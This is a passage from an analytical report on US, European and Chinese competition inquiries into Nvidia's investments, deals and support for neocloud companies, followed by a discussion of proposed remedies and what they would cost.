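The US investigation comes closest to covering neoclouds. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes a years-long inquiry, begun under President Biden, into Nvidia's stakes in other companies and whether Nvidia pressured buyers. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, reports that officials have also asked whether Nvidia offers larger chip allocations to customers who buy its networking equipment and Groq processors. That would be a tying theory, in which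 Nvidia uses access to scarce chips to sell its other products. 鲍 also notes that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is better confirmed. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, though not the specific questions. 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, found no public sign of a second request by October 29. Nvidia declined to comment on the inquiry but has promised that the platform will keep working with other chip and cloud companies.

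Another inquiry concerns whether a deal's structure can keep it out of merger review. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq for about $20 billion and hired its top executives, but did not buy the company. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a New York Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Nvidia called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The filing rules let officials look past a structure chosen to avoid a filing, but Stanciuc notes that a non-exclusive license doesn't normally transfer control. A capacity backstop would be even harder to treat as a merger, because the neocloud keeps its technology, staff and customers.

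Nvidia confirms in its filing that it has received broad requests from competition regulators, without calling them investigations. The requests cover how it allocates supply, its investments in companies that develop AI models, and its agreements with customers and partners. Those agreements could include backstops, but Nvidia doesn't mention backstops in that passage. It expects more requests and says answering them is likely to be "expensive and burdensome".

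The FTC has mainly studied partnerships between other companies. A January 2025 staff report examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. It found that some agreements required the AI lab to spend much of the investment on its partner's cloud. The staff warned that such partnerships could make switching harder and give the investor sensitive information. Both concerns could apply to Nvidia and neoclouds, but the report did not examine Nvidia's deals or find that anyone had broken the law.

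As early as June 2024, France's competition authority raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave in an opinion on generative AI. Its separate investigation of Nvidia was almost complete in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Nvidia says the authority has been asking whether gaming chips and data center chips are separate products, which would affect how it defines the market.

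The Chinese case has little to do with financing. Regulators there preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken the terms of its Mellanox purchase by offering Chinese customers weaker products, which Nvidia says US export controls required. In December, ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia in a chip-smuggling investigation. That investigation is separate from the department's competition inquiry.

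Some observers expect neocloud financing to become a competition case. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) said in August that it could expose Nvidia to an antitrust suit. In December, France hosted a summit of G7 competition authorities on the wider subject of key inputs for AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

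### Proposed remedies and their cost

The main ideas for limiting such support come from studies of the wider AI industry and from cases against other companies.

France's 2024 opinion recommended more disclosure. It suggested that the European Commission ask the largest digital platforms about their minority stakes when they report acquisitions. This request would not apply to Nvidia unless the EU added it to the list of regulated platforms, and even then it would not cover backstops and guarantees.

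Disclosure would cost neoclouds little, but publishing every term could weaken competition. If customers and rival neoclouds knew the rent Nvidia had promised, they would know the lowest price a neocloud had reason to accept. Nvidia could avoid this by giving regulators the individual contracts in confidence and publishing only totals.

The FTC's 2010 settlement with Intel shows how a limit on exclusivity could work. Intel agreed not to offer computer makers benefits for buying only its chips, and not to punish them for buying from others. A similar order would let Nvidia keep financing neoclouds while protecting those that also wanted AMD chips. It would mostly affect the Ohio site, where Nvidia might guarantee less without exclusivity.

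Reviewing linked deals together would be a bigger change. In April 2024 the CMA described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Nvidia and five other large technology companies, and said it would use merger review more to examine them. The 2023 US merger guidelines also allow the agencies to consider a series of acquisitions as a whole. For IREN, a single review would then cover the share purchase right, cloud contract and 5-gigawatt plan. Lawmakers would probably have to create a new duty to notify for backstops that don't involve shares.

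The main objection to such limits is that they would take money away from companies that compete with hyperscalers. Anthropic made a similar argument in the Justice Department's case over Google's search monopoly, after the department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. The department dropped that proposal in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of future investments instead. That September, the judge banned Google's exclusive distribution contracts but let it keep paying its partners, partly because they would suffer without the money.

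The objection is much stronger against a ban on support than against a short review. If a neocloud had to borrow $2 billion at 15% interest during a 30-day review, the delay would cost it about $25 million, or a little over 1% of the investment. A second request could add many months, and a company like Firmus might not survive that long without other funding. Regulators could reduce that risk by reviewing only large deals and allowing emergency loans during reviews.
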